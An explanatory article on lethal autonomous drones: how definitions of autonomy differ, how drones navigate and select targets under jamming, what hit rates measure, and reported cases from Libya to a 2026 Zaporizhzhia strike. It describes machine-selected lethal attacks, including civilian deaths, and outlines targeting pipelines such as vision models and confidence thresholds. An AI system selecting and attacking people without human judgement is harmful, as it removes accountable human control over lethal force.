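# Lethal autonomous drones, "slaughterbots" and the military AI statements that leave them out

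## What is a lethal autonomous drone?

A lethal autonomous drone is an armed, uncrewed aircraft that, once a person has activated it, finds and attacks a target without anyone approving that particular attack. In February 2023, more than 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a statement in The Hague on the responsible use of artificial intelligence (AI) by armed forces. The statement covered military AI in general and was not legally binding. Toby Sterling (2023), in the Reuters article *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI*, reported that human rights experts and academics criticized it for failing to address "AI-guided drones, 'slaughterbots' that could kill with no human intervention". Campaigners took the nickname "slaughterbots" from a 2017 film. Whether the criticism was fair depends partly on which drones are meant, since a drone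 can carry AI and still strike only targets that a person has chosen.

### Who chooses the target

Armed drones differ in size, range and price, but who chooses the target is the difference that matters in arguments over autonomy.

The pilot of a piloted drone watches its camera feed, finds a target, decides to attack it and steers until impact, and can turn away for as long as the radio link holds. Software may keep the aircraft level or on course, but the pilot still chooses the target and decides whether to attack. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, is the main US rulebook on autonomous weapons, and it does not apply to munitions that an operator guides by hand.

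On some drones, the pilot marks a target on the screen and software steers the drone toward it over the last stretch of the flight, a function called terminal guidance. The software has to track the target, which may be hard if the target is a truck driving under trees, but it does not have to choose it. The Department of Defense classes such weapons as "semi-autonomous" as long as the operator decides which targets to attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that works to strengthen the laws of war, takes a similar position. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) states that "locking on" to a target that someone has already defined does not by itself make a weapon autonomous.

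A lethal autonomous drone flies over an area, compares what its sensors pick up with a target profile, and attacks when the two match. The profile is a description, in sensor data, of the kind of thing to attack. The ICRC gives as examples the shape of a type of military vehicle, its infrared or radar signature, and its speed and direction. A person chooses the area and the profile but not the particular target. As the Turkish news channel Anews explained in November 2026, that person may not know precisely which target the weapon will hit, or when, or where.

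Suppose an officer learns of four enemy tanks on a valley road. A pilot could fly a drone into one of them, or mark one and let the software steer the drone into it. The officer could instead send a drone into the valley to strike tanks that match the profile of that model. A fifth tank of the same model, whose crew is trying to surrender, may match the profile just as well, and the drone could strike it before anyone has looked at it.

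Product names give little indication of whether a drone selects its own targets. A "loitering munition" is a drone that waits over an area and destroys itself when it strikes a target. The ICRC counts only "certain" loitering munitions as autonomous weapons; others wait for an operator to pick the target. The same airframe can also offer several operating modes. Video of a strike looks much the same whether a person or the drone chose the target, and Anews notes that public information does not always establish how far humans took part in an individual attack.

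### In, on and out of the loop

Soldiers and diplomats often describe human control in terms of a loop, the cycle of finding a target, deciding whether to strike it and striking it. A human is *in* the loop if the weapon cannot strike until a person has chosen or approved the target, as with piloted drones and drones with terminal guidance. A human is *on* the loop if the weapon picks and strikes targets by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. A human is *out* of the loop if the weapon picks and strikes targets by itself and nobody can stop it.

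Directive 3000.09 makes the same distinctions in different words. Its semi-autonomous weapons have a human in the loop, and its "operator-supervised" weapons have a human on the loop. The operator of a supervised weapon must be able to break off an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, including when the weapon malfunctions. The Department of Defense counts these supervised weapons as autonomous too, since the operator can veto an attack but has not chosen it.

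This kind of supervision developed around defensive weapons. SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by a Stockholm peace research institute, covers air defences such as the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun for close-range defence, as well as robotic sentry guns, guided munitions and loitering weapons. The ICRC wrote in October 2025 that armed forces generally used autonomous weapons only against military objects such as missiles, radars and warships, that many of the weapons were fixed in place, and that a human operator supervised almost all of them in real time. Most also operated where there were no civilians, or where barriers and other measures kept civilians out.

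A drone fits this pattern badly because it moves, it may be far from its operator, and the operator can stop it only over a radio link that the enemy will try to jam. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, describes the expected military use of autonomous weapons as operating where communications are poor or absent and traditional systems may not work. So a drone can take off with a human on the loop and, if it loses the link, reach its target with the human out of the loop, without any change to its software.

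When humans are "out of the loop", no person judges the specific target at the moment of attack, but someone has still written or loaded the target profile, chosen the area and launched the weapon. The ICRC objects to saying that weapons make "decisions" because a person always decides to launch, and people, not weapons, must judge whether an attack is lawful.

### Autonomy is not the same as AI

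A weapon can be autonomous without any AI. The simplest example is a landmine. Once laid, it explodes under anything heavy enough, whether a soldier, a farmer or a cow. Its target profile is a single number, the weight needed to set it off. A more complex example is an anti-radar munition, which can wait in the air for the radio signal of a particular type of radar, then fly to the signal's source. It needs a receiver and a list of signals to compare against, but no machine learning. The ICRC says autonomous weapons "may, but need not" rely on AI, and it calls mines "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons.

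Armed forces can also use AI without autonomous targeting. A drone may use a neural network to track a vehicle that its pilot has marked. An army may use AI to sift surveillance pictures and suggest targets to an officer; the ICRC leaves these "decision support systems" out of its definition because a human decides what to do with the suggestion. The phrase "AI-guided drones" in the Reuters report could describe either of these uses, or a drone that selects and attacks targets by itself. Sterling's statement that Ukraine had used facial recognition and AI-assisted targeting against Russia also leaves unclear whether a machine had selected anyone for attack.

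AI still matters to the argument because it widens what a target profile can describe. A pressure plate detects weight and a radar receiver detects radar, but picking out an armed man in a street, or a particular truck among others, takes some kind of image recognition. AI also makes the weapon harder to understand than a mine, whose trigger is known. Anews, summarising the UN's concerns, says that AI may make a weapon's behaviour more difficult to predict or explain, depending on its design and use.

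### The working definition

The most useful definition comes from the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the body that drafts texts on autonomous weapons in Geneva. Governments with opposed views on regulation worked it out together, which is a better pedigree than any national or campaigning definition can offer. In the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), LAWS standing for lethal autonomous weapon systems, such a system is an integrated combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. To engage a target is to use force against it. (The place of the word "identify" was itself a matter of dispute.)

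Three notes accompany the definition. Under the first, a system still counts if a human operator set the parameters of the target. Without this note, a government could argue that whoever wrote the target profile had selected everything that matched it, and almost no weapon would count as autonomous. Under the second, a weapon is not excluded as non-lethal just because it can be used merely to injure people or destroy objects. The third allows for later changes, including the exclusion of certain types of system.

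A Department of Defense directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Its glossary defines target selection as the identification of a target for engagement, so the definition covers identification without using the verb "identify". The use of "operator" instead of "human" also makes little difference, because the directive defines an operator as a person, as Aurel Sari (2026) points out in a paper on target selection.

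The ICRC also refers to weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. It explains that after a human activates such a weapon, the weapon uses force when information from its sensors matches a generalised target profile. By March 2026 the ICRC (2026) was using the phrases "once activated" and "without further human intervention", which are very close to the American wording.

The three definitions mostly agree on drones. All of them include a drone that finds and attacks targets that match a profile, and none includes a drone that a pilot must steer all the way to impact. They differ on mines, which the ICRC counts as autonomous weapons and Directive 3000.09 does not cover. This difference may explain some of the confusion over whether autonomous weapons exist yet. The ICRC calls their use "already a reality", but it is referring to mines and ships' guns as well as drones.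 The Congressional Research Service, whose description requires sensors and computer algorithms, wrote in March 2026 that they were "not yet in widespread development".

The hard cases lie between a target that a person has marked and a class of targets. Under the US directive, "a particular formation of enemy tanks" is a specific target group, so a weapon that attacks only a formation the operator has selected, such as the four tanks in the earlier example, is semi-autonomous even if the operator never says which tank to hit first. "Tanks of this model" is not a specific group. The directive also treats some homing missiles that find their target only after launch as semi-autonomous, so long as the crew's tactics and procedures maximize the chance that only the selected targets will be in view when the seeker switches on. Whether such a missile is autonomous therefore depends partly on how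 its crew fires it, and examining the missile alone cannot settle the question.

Delegates in Geneva discussed the same issue in September 2026, when the GGE finished its final report. By then, the draft included a sentence excluding weapons that attack a target or group of targets chosen by people. Ireland's delegate called that sentence a loophole, because the operator's original assessment becomes less reliable the longer and farther a weapon flies, according to the machine-made transcript published as the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). This is a serious objection for drones, because four tanks on a road at noon may have moved by one o'clock, and a bus may be in their place.

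The sentence stayed in, but the GGE's Chair put a narrow reading of it on record before the group adopted the report by consensus. According to the United Nations transcript of the last day, which is also automatic, the Chair said a "specific group" means targets chosen by the people planning or carrying out the attack, such as a particular formation. A weapon that picks its own targets from within a class is still covered. The Chair added that the test is what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. By that test, a drone sold for piloted use would seem to count if it also has a mode in which it finds and attacks targets by itself.

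Meeting the definition of an autonomous weapon does not make a weapon illegal. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles by itself meets all three definitions, but most of the argument is about other weapons. The definition determines which weapons a rule would cover, and the rule must then specify what is forbidden and what is allowed under certain conditions.

### Treaties, declarations and directives

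The documents that set out rules or promises about these weapons differ widely in legal force. A treaty legally binds the states that join it. One example is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), under which the GGE meets. Human Rights Watch (2026) describes it as prohibiting or restricting weapons that are excessively injurious or indiscriminate. It has protocols on particular weapons, including mines and blinding lasers, and campaigners want another on autonomous weapons. A political declaration is a public promise between governments, and a state that breaks it may be embarrassed but has broken no law. The Hague statement and the separate declaration that the United States put forward at the same summit are both political declarations. In Sterling's report, Jessica Dorsey, a law professor at Utrecht University, asked of the Hague text, "Where is the enforcement mechanism?"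 A national directive is binding only within one government. Directive 3000.09 is an order to the US Department of Defense and places no duty on any other country's forces. The department can rewrite it, though it must notify the defence committees of Congress within 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The deputy secretary can also waive the special review of autonomous weapons in cases of urgent military need.

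The GGE's text has so far become none of these. It reads like a treaty because it uses the words "prohibited" and "shall", but the experts agreed on it without deciding what kind of document it would become, and Turkey stated for the record that it creates no new legal obligations. The CCW's review conference of November 2026 did not decide this either and, as Anews reported, expects a recommendation on the legal form in 2028. In the meantime, the existing laws of war bind the users of these drones.

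## How does a drone find and strike a target by itself?

To strike a target without a pilot, a drone has to determine its position, detect possible targets, select one, follow it and steer into it. Ukrainian and Russian drones already carry software for each of these steps, but on many drones the software handles only the last few hundred metres and a pilot does the rest. Both armies are automating more of the sequence, largely because the radio links between drones and pilots keep failing.

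### Why jamming favours autonomy

A pilot steers an ordinary drone by radio, and the drone usually gets its position from navigation satellites. Jammers drown out these signals by broadcasting noise on the same frequencies. Kateryna Bondar describes two kinds of Russian jamming in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report published in March 2025 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. Portable jammers protect valuable vehicles and positions within about 200 to 300 metres, and large ones with their own generators disrupt signals over much wider areas. Bondar drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and drone makers, who also complained that hills and buildings block radio signals, that Ukrainian jammers interfere with Ukrainian drones, and that the signal can lag by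 two or three seconds. A truck at 50 km/h covers 30 or 40 metres in that time.

Terminal guidance is often enough to defeat a portable jammer. If software takes control 500 metres from the target, the drone no longer needs its radio link by the time it comes within range of a jammer with a 300-metre radius. The Hornet, an American-made loitering munition that Ukraine uses against Russian supply traffic, works this way. According to Militarnyi's *American Hornet*, it picks up its target from 300 to 500 metres away on average, which makes most vehicle-mounted jammers ineffective.

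Jamming over a wide area is harder to overcome because the drone may lose contact long before any target comes into view. It then needs software to navigate and perhaps to search for a target. Russian developers face the same problem. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) describes the Molniya, a cheap Russian strike drone that continues its attack if it loses contact with its operator after locking on to a target. The V2U drones that Ukraine intercepted in late 2025 had no modem, so there was no control signal to jam.

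Both armies could also keep the pilot and guide a drone through a long optical fibre, which can't be jammed. But Bondar points out that the cable adds weight, which reduces the drone's capacity for explosives and shortens its flight. Software adds almost no weight, and the Molniya initially cost around $300.

### From search to strike

**Navigation.** When satellite signals fail, a drone can find its position by comparing the ground below with a stored map. According to the Ukrainian defence ministry, cited in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026), a camera scans roads, rivers and the shape of the land while software looks for the same features in satellite images loaded before take-off. Between matches, the software can estimate how far the drone has moved by measuring how the ground shifts between video frames. Small errors in this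 estimate add up until the next match corrects them.

Visual navigation needs visible features. Skydio, an American drone maker, told CSIS that its system at first worked only below 30 metres, because from higher up the cameras could not pick out enough of them. The company later extended the limit to 300 metres. Snowfields and open water may cause similar trouble at any height. An expert interviewed for *Without GPS and constant communication*, an article by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, warned that an error during a 200-kilometre flight could turn a drone into a threat to friendly troops or civilians. A drone that strays off course may search for targets outside the area its operator chose.

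Once over the area, the drone looks for targets by running its camera images through a vision model, a program trained on many labelled pictures to recognise similar objects in new ones. The model typically draws a box around each object it detects and assigns it a class and a confidence score. The classes are broad. ZIR, a Ukrainian add-on kit covered in the CSIS report, distinguishes infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery, air defences, armoured vehicles and tanks. CSIS put the average recognition range in combat at about 1 km, up from 300 metres earlier, and the range in the best conditions at 2 km.

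Oleksii Hetman, a military analyst, told UNN that the software compares camera images with examples loaded earlier and adjusts the engines or control surfaces accordingly, but does not understand the situation as an operator does. (A trained network stores numerical patterns rather than the example pictures themselves, which does not affect his point.)

The drone attacks an object only if the model's confidence score reaches a threshold that someone set in advance. Suppose the model labels an object "truck" with a score of 0.87. With a threshold of 0.95, the drone flies past this truck and many others that stand half under trees. With a threshold of 0.6, it attacks the truck, and probably some tractors too. Raising the threshold reduces mistaken attacks but makes the drone miss more real targets, and no setting eliminates both errors. The score is also easy to mistake for the probability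 that the object is a truck. It measures how strongly the image resembles what the model learned as "truck", and it doesn't measure whether an army may lawfully attack the object.

A drone that selects its own targets attacks a particular vehicle once that vehicle's match to a general target profile crosses a threshold. If a pilot picks the target, the choice doesn't depend on a threshold.

**Tracking.** The drone now has to follow the same object from frame to frame while both the drone and the object move. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, showed CSIS how its module does this. The pilot flips a switch, a red square appears around a moving truck, and one algorithm follows the truck while another flies the drone. A separate neural network keeps redrawing the truck's outline. Tracking can also work without recognising the object. Bondar writes that the Molniya's software does not classify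 objects; after the operator has locked on, it follows a moving shape that stands out from its background. If the target drives behind a bus, such a tracker could start following the bus instead.

ZIR's maker claims that its terminal guidance, which steers the drone on its final approach, is accurate to roughly 90 cm against vehicles moving at up to 64 km/h. With VGI-9, another widely used Ukrainian system, the pilot can still nudge the drone towards a weak spot in the armour if the link holds. CSIS found that crews expected a hit within a "reasonable" radius, close enough to strike a tank but not always to destroy it.

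How many of these steps a drone performs alone depends on the type. In *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* ("Jamming forces AI drones in Ukraine"), a June 2026 article in a Norwegian engineering magazine, Valle (2026) wrote that pilots still flew the drones by hand and that neural networks took over for the last part. He added that full autonomy might be technically possible but was hardly desirable militarily. The Hornet fits this description less well. In *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, Teslova (2026) quoted Nick Brown, a weapons expert at the defence publisher Janes, as saying that Ukraine could launch hundreds of Hornets towards "a rough target area over 100 miles away" and use AI to direct them onto Russian military targets as they found them. This covers the whole sequence from search to strike, although Brown's description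 leaves open whether an operator with a working link confirms the target before the dive.

### What the hit rates measure

The most detailed figures are still those in the CSIS report of March 2025. Drones hit their targets about 10 to 20% of the time without autonomous navigation and about 70 to 80% with it. Interviewees from several military organisations and companies agreed on these figures, but the figures are estimates rather than trial results, and some of the people CSIS interviewed make autonomous navigation software.

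The size of the gain depends heavily on the starting hit rate. CSIS also says that small, cheap drones usually succeed 10 to 15% of the time, and that highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50% of the time. GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* reports that an unnamed Ukrainian official told Reuters in 2024 that the hit rate of manually controlled drones had fallen to 30 to 50%. A 75% hit rate is five times 15% but less than twice 40%. The software may therefore help a novice much more than an expert, which would be useful to an army short of trained pilots. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use it in half an hour to a day.

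CSIS adds that crews using the software often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. This may be the same estimate in another form rather than separate evidence, since one success in eight or nine attempts is a success rate of 11 or 12%.

These figures mostly measure steering. In CSIS's account of last-stretch guidance, the software takes over after the operator has confirmed the target. An 80% hit rate then means that four in five drones reached the target a person had picked, and does not measure how often software would pick the right target by itself.

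The figures from 2026 mainly show how fast the use of AI guidance has grown. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War published *The battlefield AI revolution is not here yet*. A year later, David Axe's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) dated the large-scale use of AI targeting to 2025 on short-range drones and 2026 on medium-range fixed-wing drones. The Ukrainian defence ministry claimed a tenfold rise in AI-guided strikes in 2026, according to Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says*. A defence source told Janes (2026) in September that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, most of them with AI guidance and targeting. Use on this scale suggests that the software helps, but the number of launches is not enough to calculate a hit rate.

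The ministry has also run large trials with short-range drones. According to Defense Daily, each drone had to fly two kilometres, detect and acquire a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it. This is harder than steering alone because the drone must also detect the vehicle. But a course with one known target can only show how often drones miss it. To measure how often they attack the wrong thing, the organisers would have to add buses, tractors and ambulances, and results from such tests are much harder to find than hit rates.

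### Cooperation between drones

Drones that exchange information could divide a search area between them, avoid striking the same vehicle twice, and take over the task of one that the enemy has shot down. People often call such a group a swarm, but they also use the word for any large number of drones. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and small drones and no infantry. According to CSIS, human operators controlled the machines remotely. In March 2025, CSIS found that drones that communicate, make decisions and adapt together existed only in small-scale experiments.

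Russian manufacturers have promised more than they have shown. Since 2021 the company Kronshtadt has promoted a combat aircraft that would direct up to ten small drones and reassign their tasks in flight. Bondar found no publicly verifiable evidence that anyone had fielded this, and her Ukrainian military contacts could not confirm its use. She thinks V2U drones may coordinate in groups of six or seven by recognising markings on each other's wings, but she says this is an inference from how they behave. More recently, *How Ukraine won the first great robot war* (Tucker, 2026) listed swarming among the methods Ukraine was using to recapture territory. Without details of how those drones shared information, it is hard to tell whether Tucker means cooperation by software or many drones attacking together.

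If cooperation does work, it could also spread mistakes. A drone whose software misidentifies a bus as a troop carrier might send the bus's position to five others. Even if all five checked with their own cameras, they would probably be running the same vision model, so they would be likely to make the same mistake.

### How recognition fails

Some failures start with the camera image. Fog, rain, snow and darkness make ordinary and infrared cameras less effective, and CSIS adds that dense towns often confuse both the software and well-trained operators. A thermal camera helps at night because a warm engine stands out, but it records temperature instead of colour, so an emblem painted on an ambulance's roof may not appear.

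The enemy deliberately causes other failures. Both sides in Ukraine put out inflatable tanks and dummy guns. CSIS credits AI with helping to expose decoys but also lists decoys among the main obstacles to automatic recognition. Both can be true at different times, because engineers retrain the models on the latest tricks and the other side then thinks of new ones. Russian crews have started painting vehicles in black and white stripes. An operator quoted in NV's *Hornet vs zebra* said the crews "should definitely keep doing it", implying that the stripes don't work, but a Hornet crew would have little reason to admit it if the stripes did work.

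A drone that hits an inflatable tank wastes its warhead. Attacking a civilian object that resembles a military one is a far worse error, and better recognition will not always prevent it. Armies move supplies in ordinary vans and trucks; Axe's article opens with a picture of a Hornet about to hit a Russian van. A model may label a minivan correctly every time, but that label does not show whether soldiers or a family are inside. Buildings present the same difficulty, since petrol stations and military fuel depots both have tanks, pumps and trucks. In July 2026 a Russian drone reportedly selected and struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia by itself and killed three civilians, according to OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026).

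Vision models also tend to do worse in conditions unlike those in their training images. Ukrainian companies often train small models on small sets of images, so the models can run on cheap chips and be updated quickly, but a small set is less likely to include a particular truck covered by a tarpaulin and seen from above in snow. More footage should help, and the company Enabled Intelligence plans to train drone AI on half a million hours of it from Ukraine, according to Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*. But drone crews film what they hope to attack, so even a huge archive could contain many more tanks than school buses, and models trained on it might do worse in another country.

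Surrender is even harder to recognise. CSIS quotes a captured Russian soldier who saw only drones, and no Ukrainian soldiers, until he surrendered. A soldier in his position has to make his intention clear to whatever is overhead. A pilot watching the video may understand raised hands or a dropped rifle, and may hold off if the gesture is ambiguous. A model with a class called "infantry" will correctly label the man as infantry whether he is fighting or surrendering. Engineers could train it to recognise raised hands, but a wounded man may be unable to raise them, and a tank crew can decide to surrender without anything changing on the outside. Higher resolution would not solve this, because whether people are surrendering depends on what they intend.

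### Small error rates and rare targets

A drone whose detector has low error rates can still attack many wrong objects if most of what it examines is not a target. Suppose, using hypothetical numbers, that 2% of the objects drones examine are lawful targets, and that the detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. If the drones attack whatever the detector flags, about a third of the objects they attack will not be lawful targets.

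Out of 10,000 objects, 200 are lawful targets. The detector flags 190 of them, along with 98 of the other 9,800 objects. The drones therefore make 288 attacks, of which 98, or about 34%, are on objects that are not lawful targets. Most people would probably guess something nearer 1%, which is the share of the 9,800 other objects that the detector flags by mistake.

In general, let *p* be the share of objects that are lawful targets, *s* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of the remaining objects that it wrongly flags. Then

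share of attacks on wrong objects = *f*(1 − *p*) / [*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)]

With the figures above, this is 0.0098 / (0.019 + 0.0098), or about 0.34. The result changes a great deal with *p*, even though the detector stays the same:

| Lawful targets among objects examined | Lawful targets attacked, per 10,000 objects | Wrong objects attacked, per 10,000 objects | Share of attacks on wrong objects |
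|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 50 | 1% |
| 10% | 950 | 90 | 9% |
| 2% | 190 | 98 | 34% |
| 1% | 95 | 99 | 51% |
| 0.1% | about 10 | about 100 | 91% |

Catching more of the real targets hardly reduces the share of wrong attacks. With *p* at 2%, a detector that caught all of them would still direct 33% of its attacks at the wrong objects. Reducing false alarms helps much more. Suppose the engineers raise the confidence threshold so that the detector wrongly flags only 0.1% of other objects but also catches only 80% of the lawful targets. The share of wrong attacks falls to about 6%, but a commander under pressure to stop a convoy may not want to let one target in five escape.

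The example leaves out several things. A drone films each object many times, and its software could require several detections in a row before an attack. That would remove some momentary errors, such as a shadow that looks like a gun barrel in one frame, but not persistent ones, since a civilian truck of the same model as an army truck looks like an army truck in every frame. A false-alarm rate of 1% may therefore be too low where soldiers and civilians drive the same vehicles. Not all of the 98 wrong objects would have people in them, since some would be wrecks, decoys or farm machinery. These percentages alone also don't determine whether a mistaken attack is unlawful.

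The 2% figure is invented, and *p* depends on where and when the drones fly. Drones over a trench line that civilians left years ago might examine almost nothing but military objects, so the same detector would make few mistakes of this kind there. On a supply road 100 miles behind the front, *p* could be far lower because the road may also carry buses, delivery vans and farm traffic, and it could change between a convoy at night and market traffic the next morning. The officer who chooses where and when to send the drones can therefore affect the share of wrong attacks more than the engineers who built the detector can, but may have only a rough idea of what *p* is.

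## Have drones already killed people without a human choosing the target?

Drones have probably killed people without a human choosing the target, although nobody has published evidence that settles any single case. An unsupervised killing is a lethal attack in which no human chose or approved the specific target. Reports of such killings go back to Libya in 2020, and the best documented is a Russian drone attack that killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. To prove that a killing was unsupervised, an investigator has to show that the drone could select targets by itself, that it was doing so on that flight, and that the death was caused by this drone rather than by a shell or a piloted drone nearby. Most reports give evidence for the first condition and assume the other two.

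### Libya, 2020

In March 2020 the Government of National Accord, the UN-backed government in Tripoli, began an offensive against forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar, using advanced weapons from Turkey. A year later the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, a group of independent investigators, reported that uncrewed combat aircraft "or" lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and Haftar's retreating troops. It added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case in the ICRC's online casebook, reprints the relevant paragraphs.

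The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes. An operator can fly it by hand, or it can steer itself using machine vision. Its manufacturer, STM, advertised machine-learning software for use against vehicles and people.

The Panel describes what the weapon could do much more firmly than what it did. A drone that does not require a radio link may still have one, and an operator may be using it. The word "or" leaves open whether a Kargu-2 or a piloted aircraft attacked any given convoy. The paragraphs also don't attribute a particular death to a Kargu-2. They mention "significant casualties", which James Vincent, in a 2021 article for The Verge that Rešlová also reprints, took to refer to Haftar's forces. But in the reprinted extract, the phrase comes right after a sentence about Pantsir S-1 air-defence systems and seems to refer to those.

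Experts disagreed about how to read the passage. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare, told Vincent that it "heavily implies" that machine-learning software selected targets. Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, accepted that the Kargu-2 could operate autonomously but said "we don't necessarily know if it was". He also pointed out that howitzers and long-range missiles took part in the same fighting, which makes it harder to attribute casualties to any one weapon. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), an analysis from the US military academy at West Point, likewise found that the Panel did not say for certain that such weapons had killed anyone. The UN declined to comment on the finding, a brief passage in a 548-page document, according to a press report archived in the AI Incident Database.

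The Future of Life Institute's *Slaughterbots are here*, a website that campaigns for a treaty, nevertheless lists the Panel's report as the "first documented use of an autonomous weapons system". Even if a Kargu-2 did select targets by itself, "first" would be doubtful. Israel's Harpy, an anti-radar munition that can circle for up to nine hours, dates from the 1980s. People who operate radars tend to be near them, so a Harpy could have killed someone in this way decades ago. Kallenborn treats the Kargu-2 differently because a child in the street doesn't emit radar signals, but image recognition might mistake the child for a soldier.

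### Swarms and target recognition, 2021 to 2023

The Future of Life Institute dates the first documented use of a drone swarm in combat to June 2021. This seems to refer to a New Scientist report from that month, which said Israeli forces had used a swarm of small drones in Gaza in May to locate, identify and attack Hamas fighters. An officer may still approve every strike, even when the drones in a swarm cooperate closely. The reports on Gaza were evidence that the drones cooperated and that AI helped find targets, but they did not establish that any drone attacked without approval.

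In October 2023, New Scientist reported on the Saker Scout, a Ukrainian drone whose maker said it could recognise 64 types of Russian military object. Here too, target recognition does not show that a drone attacks without a human decision, because it may only draw a box around a tank on the pilot's screen. The company also said that the drones had carried out some attacks by themselves, on a small scale. As a claim about use, this is more relevant than anything reported from Gaza, but it came from the company that makes the drone and did not identify a strike in which someone died.

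### A test near Bakhmut, 2024

A more specific claim emerged on 10 June 2026. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry told New Scientist about a test two years earlier, in which drones were instructed to destroy anything in a given area. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) identifies him as the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy and reports that ten quadcopters flew towards the front line near Bakhmut and two Russian soldiers died. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," Kokhanovskyy said at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*.

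If this account is accurate, it describes the clearest unsupervised killing on record, because the drones' orders covered people and nobody picked out the two soldiers. A drone ordered to destroy everything would not need very good recognition software, because it would not have to tell a soldier from a farmer.

Kokhanovskyy may have reasons to exaggerate. He is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones, and he wants Ukraine to change its rules, which prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. But his story was awkward for the government whose embassy hosted the event, which makes it somewhat less likely that he made it up entirely.

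Retellings have both weakened and strengthened the claim. In June, Small Wars Journal wrote that Kokhanovskyy had "confirmed" the killings. Two months later, the same magazine's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) placed the test near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, and used the words "if confirmed". A week after that, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* included the killings as fact. A reader who saw all three reports could easily mistake them for separate pieces of evidence.

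### The V2U and the MS001

Evidence about Russian drones comes mainly from wreckage, which Ukrainian specialists take apart and describe in public. The V2U is a fixed-wing loitering munition with a warhead of up to 3 kg and a range of 40 to 60 km. Russia has used it in combat since February 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Ukrainian military intelligence found that one contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer that can run image recognition on board. Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone* reports the agency's claim that the V2U identifies and selects its own targets. Bondar adds that the computer reportedly runs YOLOv5, a widely available program for detecting objects in images, and that it recognises vehicles, infrastructure and human activity.

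Bondar also describes an incident in May 2025 in which seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled above it, and then attacked together. She takes this as evidence that the drones selected targets by themselves and acted as a group. But she also reports that wreckage of V2Us intercepted by Ukraine in June and July 2025 still contained LTE modems, which connect over mobile phone networks, and that only those from October and November had none. An operator could therefore have spotted the vehicles in May and redirected all seven drones.

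The later V2Us are more convincing evidence because they had no modem, so nobody could have steered them. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system in combat, and that level of confidence seems about right. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, in *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă”* ("We will live in a 'Terminator' film. It's no joke"), reports that some V2U tests covered only the last stretch of flight, after a person had selected the target.

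The MS001 is an upgraded Shahed, the long-range attack drone that Iran designed and Russia uses in large numbers. Ukrainian air defences intercepted one in the Sumy region, and a Ukrainian major general described it publicly. According to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, the drone's Jetson Orin computer can perform 67 trillion operations per second. That is ample for recognising objects, and Tom's Hardware reports that the general said the computer did this.

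But a Shahed with a powerful computer may also have a human pilot. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian news site, reported that a Shahed shot down in June 2025 carried the same computer, and cited a Ukrainian specialist who thought operators could guide it over long distances using relay aircraft. The site also described another upgraded Shahed that may have sent back live video for targeting. The reports on the MS001 describe what it carries and what it might do, but don't connect it to any particular death.

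### Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian fixed-wing drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, failed to clear an apartment building, and exploded against a wall. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Tom's Hardware adds that the drone exploded near people sheltering below. The OECD's summary of the incident wrongly describes the drone as striking the petrol station.

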